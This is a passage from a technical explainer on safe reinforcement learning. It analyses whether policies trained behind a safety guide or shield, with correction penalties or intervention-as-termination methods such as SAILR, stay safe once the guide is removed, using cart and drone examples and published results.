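and if $\beta$ is at least 1, the maximum lies at $c=0.5+1/(2\beta)$. A longer move pays off from the far position, while from the near one the guide absorbs the excess for a small fee. With $\beta=1.5$ the network proposes 0.83 metres. In an unguided run from the near position, the cart hits the wall with a third of a metre still to go. With $\beta=10$ the overshoot is 5 centimetres. So the optimum is unsafe for every finite $\beta$, although the guide works perfectly and training has found the true maximum.

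Real networks are much more flexible than this one, but a network of fixed size, such as the two hidden layers of 64 units that Pfrommer and colleagues use, still cannot represent every policy. Cao and Borrelli remark that a finite network rarely reproduces the corrected actions exactly in many states at once. The corrected policy often has a kink where the guide starts to intervene, and a smooth network can only approximate it.

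The proof also requires the guide to leave its own output unchanged when the base policy proposes it. The optimization in the previous section meets this requirement whenever it has a solution. When it has none, the guide relaxes its constraints and returns a compromise between staying close to the proposal and reducing the violations. If the base policy then proposed that compromise, the guide might move it further, so even the corrected policy could incur a penalty. The comparison in the proof does not hold in those states. Such states should be rare, but they are the ones in which the machine is in most danger.

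The proof doesn't need an accurate model. Even with a wrong model, the guide leaves actions it has already corrected unchanged, so the optimal base policy still chooses actions that the guide wouldn't change. Whether those actions are safe does depend on the model. If the guide's model says that a car on a wet road can stop in 25 metres when it needs 50, the base policy will learn to brake at 25 metres, and the car will crash with or without the guide. Removing the guide doesn't make the car less safe in this case, but it does make the mistake harder to fix, because an engineer can correct the guide by changing one number but has to retrain the policy.

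Finally, the agreement extends only to states that the policy visits. The proof contains a slip here. Pfrommer and colleagues weight the states by how often the unguided policy would visit them, but the objective averages over guided runs. The slip is harmless at a true optimum, provided the average includes the start of each run. Guided and unguided runs begin in the same states. The two distributions agree there, so both kinds of run reach the same next states with the same probabilities, and the argument repeats at every later step. If the optimum is not reached, an unguided run can end up in states that the objective did not cover.

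A gust of wind or an unusual starting position could have the same effect even for an optimal policy. A guide computes a new correction in any state where its problem has a solution, but without the guide, the system applies whatever action the network outputs. Cao and Borrelli's guarantees for their own method also cover only the training states, and they conclude that a filter at run time "remains a sensible fallback".

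### Stopping short of the best score

Pfrommer and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on gradient ascent "effectively" maximizing the objective. Their wording later became more careful. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the penalty "allows for the safety guide to be removed after training", while in the published abstract they promise "a provably safe optimal base policy". Optimality is a demanding condition because a policy gradient works from noisy estimates and may settle on a policy that is only better than its neighbours. The researchers also suggest that the mismatch between the base policy and the guided runs decays to zero as training progresses, but their theorem covers only the end point and gives no rate of progress towards it.

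The same comparison gives a bound for imperfect training, which Pfrommer and colleagues do not state. Let $J^*$ be the best penalized score that any policy could achieve, and suppose training ends with a policy $\pi$ whose score is within $g$ of it. The corrected version of $\pi$ cannot score more than $J^*$, so

$$\beta D=J^p(\pi^{\text{safe}})-J^p(\pi)\le J^*-J^p(\pi)\le g,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\le\frac{g}{\beta}.$$

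For a perfect optimum, the shortfall $g$ is zero and every positive $\beta$ gives the same result. Otherwise, a larger $\beta$ gives a tighter bound. The shortfall includes both the limits of the network and the failures of the search. The cart with the shared proposal scores $-0.167$ at $\beta=1.5$, and the best possible score is zero, so $g=0.167$. The bound is therefore $0.167/1.5\approx0.11$, and the actual average distance is half that.

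Nobody knows $J^*$ for a real task, so engineers cannot calculate $g$, but they can measure $D$ by recording the corrections in guided runs. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the designer can evaluate $d$ in any region of the state space, which also shows where the base policy is most dangerous. The bound is mainly useful for explaining why $\beta$ matters in practice although it drops out of the theorem.

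The drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show how much the correction penalty can matter. Their penalty was the squared correction to each action, and the task was to fly a figure of eight whose ends lay slightly outside the permitted area. The maximum return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return in guided runs | Return in unguided runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
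| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The difference between the middle and right-hand columns shows that not every positive weight is enough in practice. All four policies broke constraints once the guide was off, though less often at larger weights. The guided returns give almost no indication of this problem. An engineer who tuned the weight on guided runs would choose 1 and get a policy that is nearly useless without the guide. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that an optimal policy would never trigger a correction, but that training is not guaranteed to produce such a policy.

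A larger weight is not necessarily better, because the bound depends on $g/\beta$ and a heavier penalty can increase $g$ by making the search harder. Cao and Borrelli show that once the weight $\lambda$ is large, the step size that keeps training stable shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. When they reduced the steps accordingly in a simulated car race, the policy failed to learn to drive.

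### From small corrections to crashes

A small $D$ is a good sign, but it does not directly limit the number of violations, partly because a squared distance is not a probability. The cart's proposal with a mean of 0.45 metres has a squared distance of only 0.0043 from its corrected version, yet about 31 per cent of its draws would hit the wall. A policy that made this proposal at every step could still be within 0.0064 points of the best score at $\beta=1.5$.

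Errors also accumulate without the guide. Suppose a guided and an unguided run start from the same state with the same random numbers, and at each step the unguided policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of departing from the guided behaviour. The chance that the two runs still match after 250 steps is $0.999^{250}\approx0.78$, so about 22 per cent of unguided runs will have departed at some point. The guide undoes each departure as it occurs, so the log of a guided run would contain about one correction per thousand steps and no sign of this build-up.

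The policy may recover after a departure without violating a constraint. Removing the guide could therefore cause crashes in anywhere from none of the runs, if the policy always recovers, to 22 per cent of them, if every departure ends in a crash. The average correction cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in what happens after the departure, in states that guided runs may never have reached.

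With a different distance, the penalty would at least have led to a proper bound. Let $D_{\text{KL}}$ be the average KL divergence between the corrected and the proposed distribution in guided runs of $T$ steps, in the order that the guide already uses. Then

$$\Pr[\text{crash, unguided}]\ \le\ \Pr[\text{crash, guided}]+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\,D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

This holds because the per-step divergences add up to the divergence between whole runs, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts that total into a bound on the difference in probability. The KL divergence is also far more sensitive to the cart's unsafe proposal, at about 0.53, more than a hundred times the squared distance. But for the bound to keep the extra risk below one percentage point over 250 steps, $D_{\text{KL}}$ must stay below 0.0000008. With $\beta=1.5$, the $g/\beta$ bound would guarantee this only if training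 ended within about a millionth of a point of the best score, so even this version could hardly certify a real policy.

Researchers in imitation learning have known about the underlying problem for years. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that a policy's actions determine what it observes next, so ordinary statistical guarantees don't apply. Those guarantees assume that the examples in training and in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. Their solution is to train the policy repeatedly so that it performs well on the observations it brings about itself. This is difficult for a guided agent on real hardware, because the guide exists to keep the machine out of some of the situations the policy would otherwise bring about.

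A simulated race in Cao and Borrelli shows the effect of small copying errors. An expert driver with a guide never broke the limits in 120 test episodes. Networks that learned to copy this corrected driving, and then drove without a guide, broke them in about 7 per cent of episodes (24 of 360), although every action they had copied was safe. Networks trained on the expert's uncorrected driving did worse, with violations in about 15 per cent of episodes. The best method in the study reduced the violation rate to 1 per cent by following each imitation step with several steps that pulled the network's actions towards their corrected versions. Their analysis suggests that most of the gain came from the data, because the safety steps changed which states the car visited while it was collecting training examples.

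*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why continuous actions are harder to imitate than a short list of choices. (This is Daniel Pfrommer, not the Samuel Pfrommer of the safety guide.) With a short list, a learner can often pick exactly the expert's action, and earlier work showed that the total error then grows at most polynomially with the length of the run. With continuous actions, a learner that sees $n$ examples of a simple function can get its average error down to about $1/n$ and still almost never match the function exactly. The learner therefore departs from the expert at least slightly at practically every step, and how fast the errors grow depends on whether the machine damps or amplifies them.

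Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of systems that look harmless because disturbances die out both when the machine runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Yet for any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from the expert's data alone, there is a system in the family on which the error in use grows at least as fast as $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. Over 250 steps that factor is about 200,000, so in practice the error reaches the ceiling. The result doesn't apply directly to the drone, because that agent practises on the machine and its guide uses the exact equations, while the learner in the theorem has neither advantage. They also prove that if disturbances die out while the learned policy is in control, the policy performs worse than the expert by at most a constant multiple of its average error on the expert's states, however long the run. If the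 guide is to be removed, it therefore matters at least as much that the base policy corrects its own small errors as that those errors are small.

### The drone without its guide

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and controls its thrust and torque. The drone loses 0.01 points per step for each unit of height and each unit of sideways distance, so it should hover low and in the centre. The task is a reasonable test because the best place to hover is right at the guide's lower height limit. The drone also loses one point plus twice its impact speed if it hits the ground, and one point plus five times its rotation speed if it tilts too far.

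The guide planned 15 steps ahead, and $\beta$ was 1.5. Training lasted a million steps, in batches of 5,000 steps. Each episode lasted at most 250 steps, or five seconds of flight. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary policy gradient agent without a guide.

In tests with the guide switched off, the agent trained with it quickly reached an average episode length of the full 250 steps. The agent never received the crash penalty in about 4,000 training episodes, so it cannot have learned to avoid crashes by experiencing them. This is good evidence that a base policy can learn to fly unguided without first making the mistakes that the guide prevents.

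It is weaker evidence that the penalty was responsible. Pfrommer and colleagues report no results for an agent trained with the guide but without the penalty. Hovering in one place does not require steep tilts, so such an agent might have stayed upright anyway. Without that comparison, we can't separate the effect of the penalty from the ease of the task.

The averages also cover only five runs, too few to show how often training goes wrong. If one trained policy in ten were unsafe without the guide, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that all five runs would produce safe policies. An engineer can train many policies in a simulator and discard the unsafe ones, but identifying them on a real drone may require risky flights without the guide.

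Episode length is also a lenient measure of safety. The guide's limits on height and tilt are stricter than the ones that end an episode, so an unguided drone could cross both of the guide's limits and still complete its 250 steps. The simulator also used the same equations as the guide, so the test doesn't measure how well the policy would perform on a real drone, whose motion would depart from those equations.

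An average of 250 also cannot rule out rare failures. If the unguided policy had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each step, the average would drop to about 221, which would be visible on the graph. With a chance of one in 100,000, the average would be 249.7, which would look the same as a perfect score. At 50 steps per second, a drone with that failure rate would crash about once every 33 minutes of flight.

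## What the penalty does to learning

Markgraf and colleagues trained agents behind a guide with and without a penalty on four simulated tasks, a comparison that the drone experiment lacked. A guide can remove information that an agent needs to improve. They found that a penalty often restores this information, although it made the agent worse in some tasks. The guide stayed on in every test, so the study doesn't show that it can be switched off after training.

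### Nothing pulls the proposal back

Because of action aliasing, the cart earns the same reward for proposing 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0 metres when the wall is 0.5 metres away, so the reward does not discourage the larger proposals.

A penalty of $w$ times the squared correction makes these proposals different:

| Proposal (metres) | Penalty | Slope of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.16w | 0.8w |
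| 1.0 | 0.25w | 1.0w |

The slope is the increase in penalty per extra metre, and it determines how strongly training pulls the proposal back. It shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches 0.5 metres. A fixed penalty for every correction would have no slope between 0.6 and 0.9 metres, because both proposals would receive the same penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents often did better with a penalty proportional to the correction than with a fixed penalty or none.

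Random exploration can make aliasing worse. Suppose the cart loses one point for every metre it stops short of the wall, and the agent draws its proposals from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the mean is 0.5, half the draws fall short and the average loss is 0.04 points. If the mean is 0.9, almost none fall short, and the agent loses no points for the excess because the guide removes it. Without a penalty, training therefore pushes the mean past the wall.

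With several action variables, aliasing can affect only some directions. If a robot proposes to move 0.9 metres forwards and 0.3 metres sideways, and there is a wall 0.5 metres ahead, the guide shortens the forward move to 0.5 metres and leaves the sideways move alone. The agent can still learn how far to go sideways. If a second wall limits the sideways move to 0.2 metres, the guide shortens both moves. Every proposal beyond both walls then leads to the same corner, so the agent learns nothing from small changes in either direction.

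### The guide as part of the environment

Engineers can connect the guide to the learning algorithm in two ways. The simpler way is to treat the guide as part of the environment, which requires no changes to the algorithm. The agent proposes an action and receives a reward and a new state, as if any limit on the action came from the machine itself.

Many algorithms train a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy. One common kind of critic takes a state $x$ and an action $u$ and estimates the return that will follow, written $q(x,u)$. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it outputs a single action instead of a bell curve, the training program can follow the critic's slope:

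$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u q(x,u)\big].$$

The second factor shows which change in the action would raise the estimated return, and the first shows how to change the network's parameters to produce that change.

When the guide is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. All the proposals that the guide maps to one safe action lead to the same reward and the same next state, so their true values are equal. For the cart, an accurate critic has zero slope from 0.5 metres upwards, so the update there is also zero.

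Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and then let a policy follow the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a guide, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the guide in the environment, the policy settled on proposing an unsafe action, and the guide's corrected version was not the best action.

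A less accurate critic can help here. Neural networks tend to round off sharp corners, so a learned critic may keep a slight slope just beyond 0.5 metres. If the best move is 0.3 metres, that slope may bring the proposal back into the safe range.

### The guide as the last layer of the policy

The alternative is to make the guide the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns only the value of corrected actions, and the training program calculates how each corrected action would change if the policy's proposed action changed.

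Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built an early guide of this kind, which they call a safety layer. It predicts how an action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, over one step. If $c$ is the present value, $C$ is its upper limit and $g$ is a list of sensitivities from a small neural network, the predicted value after action $a$ is $c+g^\top a$. When at most one limit matters at a time, the nearest safe action to a proposal $\mu$ has a simple formula:

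$$a^*=\mu-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g^\top\mu+c-C}{g^\top g}\Big).$$

For the cart, $c$ is its position, −0.5 metres, and the wall is at $C=0$. Each metre of movement changes the position by one metre, so $g=1$. A proposed move of 0.9 metres gives $\lambda=0.4$ and a corrected move of 0.5 metres.

Dalal and colleagues trained the sensitivities on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship. Agents with the layer never crossed a boundary in ten training runs per task. For comparison, they trained agents without the layer and penalized them for coming close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at every width. Recorded training episodes also show the layer correcting the spaceship less often as training went on, although the agent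 received no penalty for being corrected. They did not report tests of the trained policies without the layer, so the recordings are only a hint that an agent can learn to make the corrections itself.

The formula also shows where aliasing goes in this arrangement. Whenever the guide corrects a proposal, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu}=I-\frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g},$$

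where $I$ is the identity matrix. This matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, turns any change along $g$ into zero. For the cart it is $1-1=0$. For the robot facing one wall, it keeps the sideways component and deletes the forward one. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-deficient, because its output covers fewer directions than its input.

The critic may have learned correctly that 0.3 metres is a better move than 0.5, but the update multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Because the zero comes from the guide's geometry, inexactness in the critic can't help, though it might when the guide is in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage when the guide is in the policy.

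### When the arrangement makes no difference

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable return, but this does not determine what the base policy proposes. Their proof lets the agent choose any proposal that the guide maps to the right safe action, so without a penalty, proposals of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 metres are all optimal for a cart that should stop at the wall. An agent can therefore achieve the best return with the guide and still hit the wall without it.

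For some algorithms the two arrangements also train identically. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, has a policy that draws random actions and a critic $v(x)$ that takes only the state as input. It judges an action with terms of the form

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma v(x_{t+1})-v(x_t),$$

which measure whether a step went better than the critic predicted. The rewards and states are the same whether the program records the proposal or the corrected action, so $\delta_t$ is too.

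The update also depends on the probability of the chosen action. Corrected actions complicate this because the guide changes every proposed move beyond the wall to a move of exactly 0.5 metres. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, warn that a corrected policy is not generally optimal if training ignores the correction. They also show that the update remains unbiased if it uses the probability of the original proposal, a result that Markgraf and colleagues use. Both arrangements then make the same updates from the same starting point, without differentiating through the guide.

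### Three ways to restore the slope

When the guide is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract the squared correction from the reward. The critic then learns the task return minus the discounted sum of future penalties, and this value falls as the proposed action moves further past the limit.

A reward penalty can't fix the Jacobian when the guide is in the policy. Some researchers instead add the squared correction, which Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss, directly to the policy's training loss. The gradient of this loss bypasses the guide and pulls the proposal back towards the safe range.

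But this pull shrinks to zero at the boundary. With step size $\alpha$, each update multiplies the cart's excess by $1-2w\alpha$. If $w=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, an excess of 0.4 metres shrinks to about 4 centimetres after ten updates and to less than a hundredth of a millimetre after fifty. The excess never reaches zero, so in this idealized case the proposal never enters the safe range, where the critic's slope could move it to a better action such as 0.3 metres. In Markgraf and colleagues' demonstration, the policy also stopped at the boundary.

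Their new remedy is a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the discounted sum of future corrections from the original proposal. The policy follows the task critic through the guide and the penalty critic around it:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(x)\,\nabla_{u} q_{\text{task}}(x,u^{\text{safe}})\big]-\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\big].$$

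Here $u^{\text{safe}}$ is the corrected action, and the slope of the task critic is taken at that action.

Accounting for later penalties can move the policy's proposals inside the limit. Suppose the cart drives up to the wall, and the policy then proposes another 0.1 metres. The guide has to correct this second move, which adds a penalty of $0.01w$. If the cart had stopped 0.1 metres short, the second move would have needed no correction. The penalty critic includes that later penalty in the value of the first move, but the per-sample loss does not. In the demonstration, the policy with a penalty critic did reach the interior of the safe range.

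### Four tasks and four weights

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies on a pendulum, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a robot that steers around three obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They used A2C and TD3, which has a deterministic policy and an action-value critic. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, with seven training runs per setting, and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds.

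Without a remedy, the A2C results were identical in both arrangements, as the proof requires. With TD3, the guide in the policy did slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. On the quadrotor task, for example, the average return was −66 with the guide in the policy and −49 with it in the environment. (All returns here are negative, so values closer to zero are better.)

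When the guide was part of the policy, both remedies improved the TD3 results on all four tasks. With the best weight, the penalty critic raised the quadrotor's return to −44. The per-sample loss worked better for navigation, where it raised the return from −51 to −26. The fastest route in that task passes close to the obstacles, so the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, and a loss that stops at the boundary does not hurt performance. These comparisons somewhat favor the remedies, because each remedy's result is the best of four weights, while the unmodified method had only one version.

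For TD3 with the guide in the environment, the effect of the reward penalty depended heavily on the task. Each cell shows the average number of corrections in guided tests, followed by the average return:

| Weight | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 / −11.5 | 194 / −49.4 | 84 / −34.2 | 17 / −16.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 / −13.2 | 170 / −49.8 | 86 / −34.2 | 3.1 / −18.7 |
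| 0.5 | 0 / −29.3 | 64 / −43.8 | 80 / −32.7 | 0.4 / −20.0 |
| 1 | 0.07 / −23.3 | 66 / −43.3 | 94 / −39.1 | 0 / −23.1 |
| 2 | 0 / −45.5 | 46 / −42.8 | 97 / −48.1 | 0 / −20.9 |

With the penalty, the quadrotor needed fewer corrections and achieved a better return. In the building, the corrections disappeared but the return fell. The pendulum policy needed almost no corrections to begin with, and the largest penalty weight made its return about four times worse.

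Navigation is the most worrying case, because the two largest weights led to more corrections. The pattern was stronger with A2C, whose average count rose from 57 without a penalty to 100 with a weight of 1 or 2, while its return fell from −19 to as low as −56. Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task. The squared penalty may also contribute, because it gives an agent little reason to avoid small, frequent corrections. One hundred corrections of 0.01 add up to a penalty of only $0.01w$, while a single correction of 0.4 adds $0.16w$.

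For A2C on the pendulum, a moderate penalty made an enormous difference. The return improved from −177 to −25 with a weight of 0.5, then fell back to −156 with a weight of 2. (The published A2C figures for the building are less reliable. The per-sample results repeat the TD3 numbers exactly, and two methods that should be equivalent have different results, so the table probably contains a copying error.)

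Including the guide in the policy also made TD3 training 3 to 12 times slower, because the program had to differentiate through an optimization problem. The slowdown was smallest in the navigation task, which had the simplest guide. If the guide is removed after training, the slowdown ends with it. Newer designs may reduce the slowdown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the solver with a closed-form formula, much as Dalal and colleagues did, and *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to approximate the correction.

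The zeros in the building column are the closest thing to evidence about whether the guide can be removed. If the guide corrects nothing in a run, an unguided run with the same starting point and disturbances would be identical. But each policy was tested only ten times, and a policy that needed the guide in one episode out of five would still have about an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten without a correction. A count above zero doesn't show how large the corrections were or whether the machine would have crashed without them.

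### When learning stops altogether

Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence problems with TD3 when the guide was in the environment, and they attribute this to the imperfect critic. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this arrangement can fail too. They trained agents with soft actor-critic on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, and in 4 of 10 runs the agent never learned. Those runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others.

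In one stalled run, the guide mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that did not stall. The estimate was nearly flat even for actions the guide did not change, so the policy had almost no gradient to follow.

With a correction penalty weight of 0.3, all four failing runs recovered and the successful ones did no worse. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially. Kushwaha and Biron also tried a critic that learned from corrected actions while the policy used its estimates for uncorrected proposals. One of ten runs stalled despite the penalty.

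They then tested the trained policies without the guide, which Markgraf and colleagues did not do. The table gives the share of episodes that broke a limit covered by the guide, averaged over five policies. The comparison agents used soft actor-critic without a guide or any safety penalty.

| Task | Trained without a guide | Trained with a guide, tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 32.4% | 29.5% |
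| CartPole, tracking | 58.0% | 15.3% |
| Quadrotor in a plane, tracking | 39.2% | 2.1% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, balancing | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, tracking | 2.0% | 0.0% |

A penalty weight that is large enough to get learning started can still be too small for the guide to be removed safely. In CartPole balancing, the penalty fixed the stalled runs, and the guided policies broke none of the protected limits in the main tests, but without the guide they were nearly as unsafe as agents that had never had one. The planar quadrotor agents learned much more of the constraint. That improvement may not come entirely from the correction penalty, because these agents also had a second penalty in the policy's loss for proposals that violated the guide's conditions.

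### No margin at the boundary

A policy trained with the per-sample loss may end up exactly at the guide's limit. That is harmless while the guide is on. Once the guide is removed, a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve centred on the limit will cross the limit half the time.

For only 0.1 per cent of draws to cross the limit, the mean has to stay about 3.1 standard deviations inside it. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the cart has to aim for 0.19 metres instead of 0.5. A machine that operates at its limit for 250 steps needs a larger margin, because each step adds to the risk of crossing. Keeping the total risk to 0.1 per cent takes a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations, which would reduce the cart's target to 0.05 metres.

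A reward penalty doesn't reliably create this margin either. Take the noisy cart that loses one point per metre when it stops short, and hold its standard deviation at 0.1. With a squared penalty on each correction, the best mean depends on the weight:

| Penalty weight | Best mean (metres) | Draws that cross without the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.477 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 10% |

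Getting down to 0.1 per cent would take a weight of about 18,000, and the experiments above show that much smaller weights can spoil learning.

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by switching off the random exploration after training and using only the mean. The cart would then stop 2.3 centimetres from the wall with a weight of 10, but would hit it every time with a weight of 1. Even a good mean needs some margin for errors in the sensors and the model.

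It is easier to build the margin into the guide during training. Pfrommer and colleagues' guide already has one, because it shifts any bell curve that would cross the limit too often. Dalal and colleagues kept their ball between 0.1 and 0.9 when the true limits were 0 and 1, to leave room for its momentum, and *FAITH* includes a safety margin in its test for acceptable actions. If the guide stops the cart 0.31 metres short of the real wall during training, a policy centred on the guide's limit will cross the wall in only 0.1 per cent of draws. With a weight of 1, though, the best mean lies 8.6 centimetres beyond the guide's limit, so the margin would have to be about 0.4 metres to keep that rate.

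## Treating each intervention as the end of the episode

With a correction penalty, a run continues after the guide steps in, and the agent keeps collecting rewards that it might not have earned alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method called SAILR, in which a backup policy takes control when the agent proposes something too dangerous. The learning algorithm instead treats that moment as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, and receives no data on what the backup policy does next.

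Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR so that engineers can remove the guide after training, partly because a guide may need heavy computation that is available only during training. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on how often the base policy fails in unguided runs, even if training is imperfect, whereas Theorem 3 of Pfrommer and colleagues applies only if training reaches a perfect optimum.

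### When the backup policy takes over

A backup policy, like the braking controller in the first section, only has to keep the machine safe and can be useless at the task. The guide also needs an estimate of danger, $\bar Q(s,a)$. This is the probability of a failure if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy $\mu$ controls it from then on, with later failures counting for less. The guide compares the danger of the agent's proposal with the danger of handing over immediately:

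$$\bar A(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu).$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference an advantage. Here, a positive advantage means the proposed action is riskier than the backup policy. The guide intervenes if the advantage exceeds a threshold $\eta$. If the proposal carries a 4 per cent risk and the backup policy a 1 per cent risk, the advantage is 0.03. A guide with $\eta=0$ intervenes, while one with $\eta=0.05$ allows the action.

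The advantage rule always leaves at least one action open, because the least dangerous action in a state can't be more dangerous than following the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property "partial", and their proof depends on it. Blocking everything above a fixed level of danger doesn't guarantee this property. If the machine reaches a state where even the backup policy would fail 60 per cent of the time, a guide with a fixed limit of 5 per cent might block every action there, although there is no safe alternative.

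If the danger estimates are exact and $\eta=0$, the guided agent is at least as safe as the backup policy. Let $F$ be the probability of failure from the start of a run, again with later failures discounted. Then

$$F(\text{guided})=F(\mu)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\bar A(s,a)\big]\le F(\mu),$$

where the average covers the actions that the machine carries out, and none of them adds danger on average. The backup policy therefore has to be safe only from the starting states, not from everywhere.

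Real estimates are not exact, so Wagener and colleagues define which ones are good enough. A rule is $\sigma$-admissible if $\bar Q$ stays between 0 and $\gamma$ in safe states and satisfies

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and a failure counts as danger 1. In words, the danger of an action must be at least the discounted average danger of wherever it leads, give or take the slack $\sigma$. The backup policy's true danger satisfies this with no slack, and so can a more pessimistic estimate.

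Slack can raise the failure probability of guided runs by up to $(\sigma+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$, which is a hundred times $\sigma+\eta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. If an estimate differs from an admissible one by up to 0.001, the slack can reach 0.002, which weakens the guarantee by 20 percentage points. Planning ahead with an exact model reduces the slack, but each planning step only multiplies it by $\gamma$, so halving it takes 69 steps.

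### Building the surrogate problem

The agent learns in an altered version of the task, which Wagener and colleagues call the surrogate problem. Suppose the backup policy takes over at step 40 of a guided run. The training program keeps everything before that step unchanged. At step 40 it records the action the agent proposed, not the backup policy's action, and gives it a reward of −1. It then adds an artificial final state in which every later reward is zero, and discards the rest of the run.

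The reward in the surrogate problem is therefore

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the guide would block } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{in the final state},\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The guide changes no actions before its first intervention, so the steps recorded until then come from the base policy alone. This avoids the mismatch between proposed and corrected actions that complicated training in the previous section. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use the data without differentiating through the guide.

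The −1 is usually a small part of the penalty for an intervention. Wagener and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 0.5 per step expects a discounted total of 50, and it loses all of that when an intervention ends the episode. A crash would also end the rewards, but without the extra −1, so an intervention is worse for the agent than a crash.

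For the cart in front of the wall, the −1 works like a fixed penalty because it is the same for every proposal beyond the wall. An agent that sometimes tries shorter moves can discover that they let the run continue. But if all its proposals lie far beyond the wall, it can't learn from the reward which way to change them.

### What the theorem guarantees without the guide

Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which its return in the surrogate problem falls short of the best possible. In unguided runs on the original task, its failure probability satisfies

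$$F(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \bar Q(\text{start},\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the backup policy fails 1 per cent of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, and both $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are zero. The unguided policy then fails at most 3 per cent of the time.

The second guarantee concerns the return $V$. For any other policy $\pi^*$, such as the best safe one,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,$$

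where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that the guide would have interrupted $\pi^*$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an interruption probability of 0.001, the guide costs at most 0.2 in return, on a scale that runs up to 100. (An earlier line of the proof is tighter and gives about 0.1.) The agent can't learn to do something that the guide never lets it finish, so an overcautious guide leaves a permanent mark on the policy, even after its removal.

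The safety guarantee follows from a simple division of cases. An unguided run can fail without the agent ever proposing a blocked action. The guide would not have intervened in such a run, so guided runs fail this way at least as often. Otherwise, the agent proposes a blocked action at some point before the failure. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{failure, unguided}]\ \le\ \Pr[\text{failure, guided}]+\Pr[\text{blocked proposal}].$$

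The remaining step is to show that a well-trained policy rarely proposes blocked actions. If a policy sometimes proposes them, we can move that probability to an allowed action in the same state. The new policy avoids the −1 penalty and keeps all other rewards, so its return is higher by at least the probability of a blocked proposal. If the original policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, that probability can't exceed $\varepsilon$, because the new policy would then beat the optimum. With a penalty of size $R$ instead of 1, the limit is $\varepsilon/R$.

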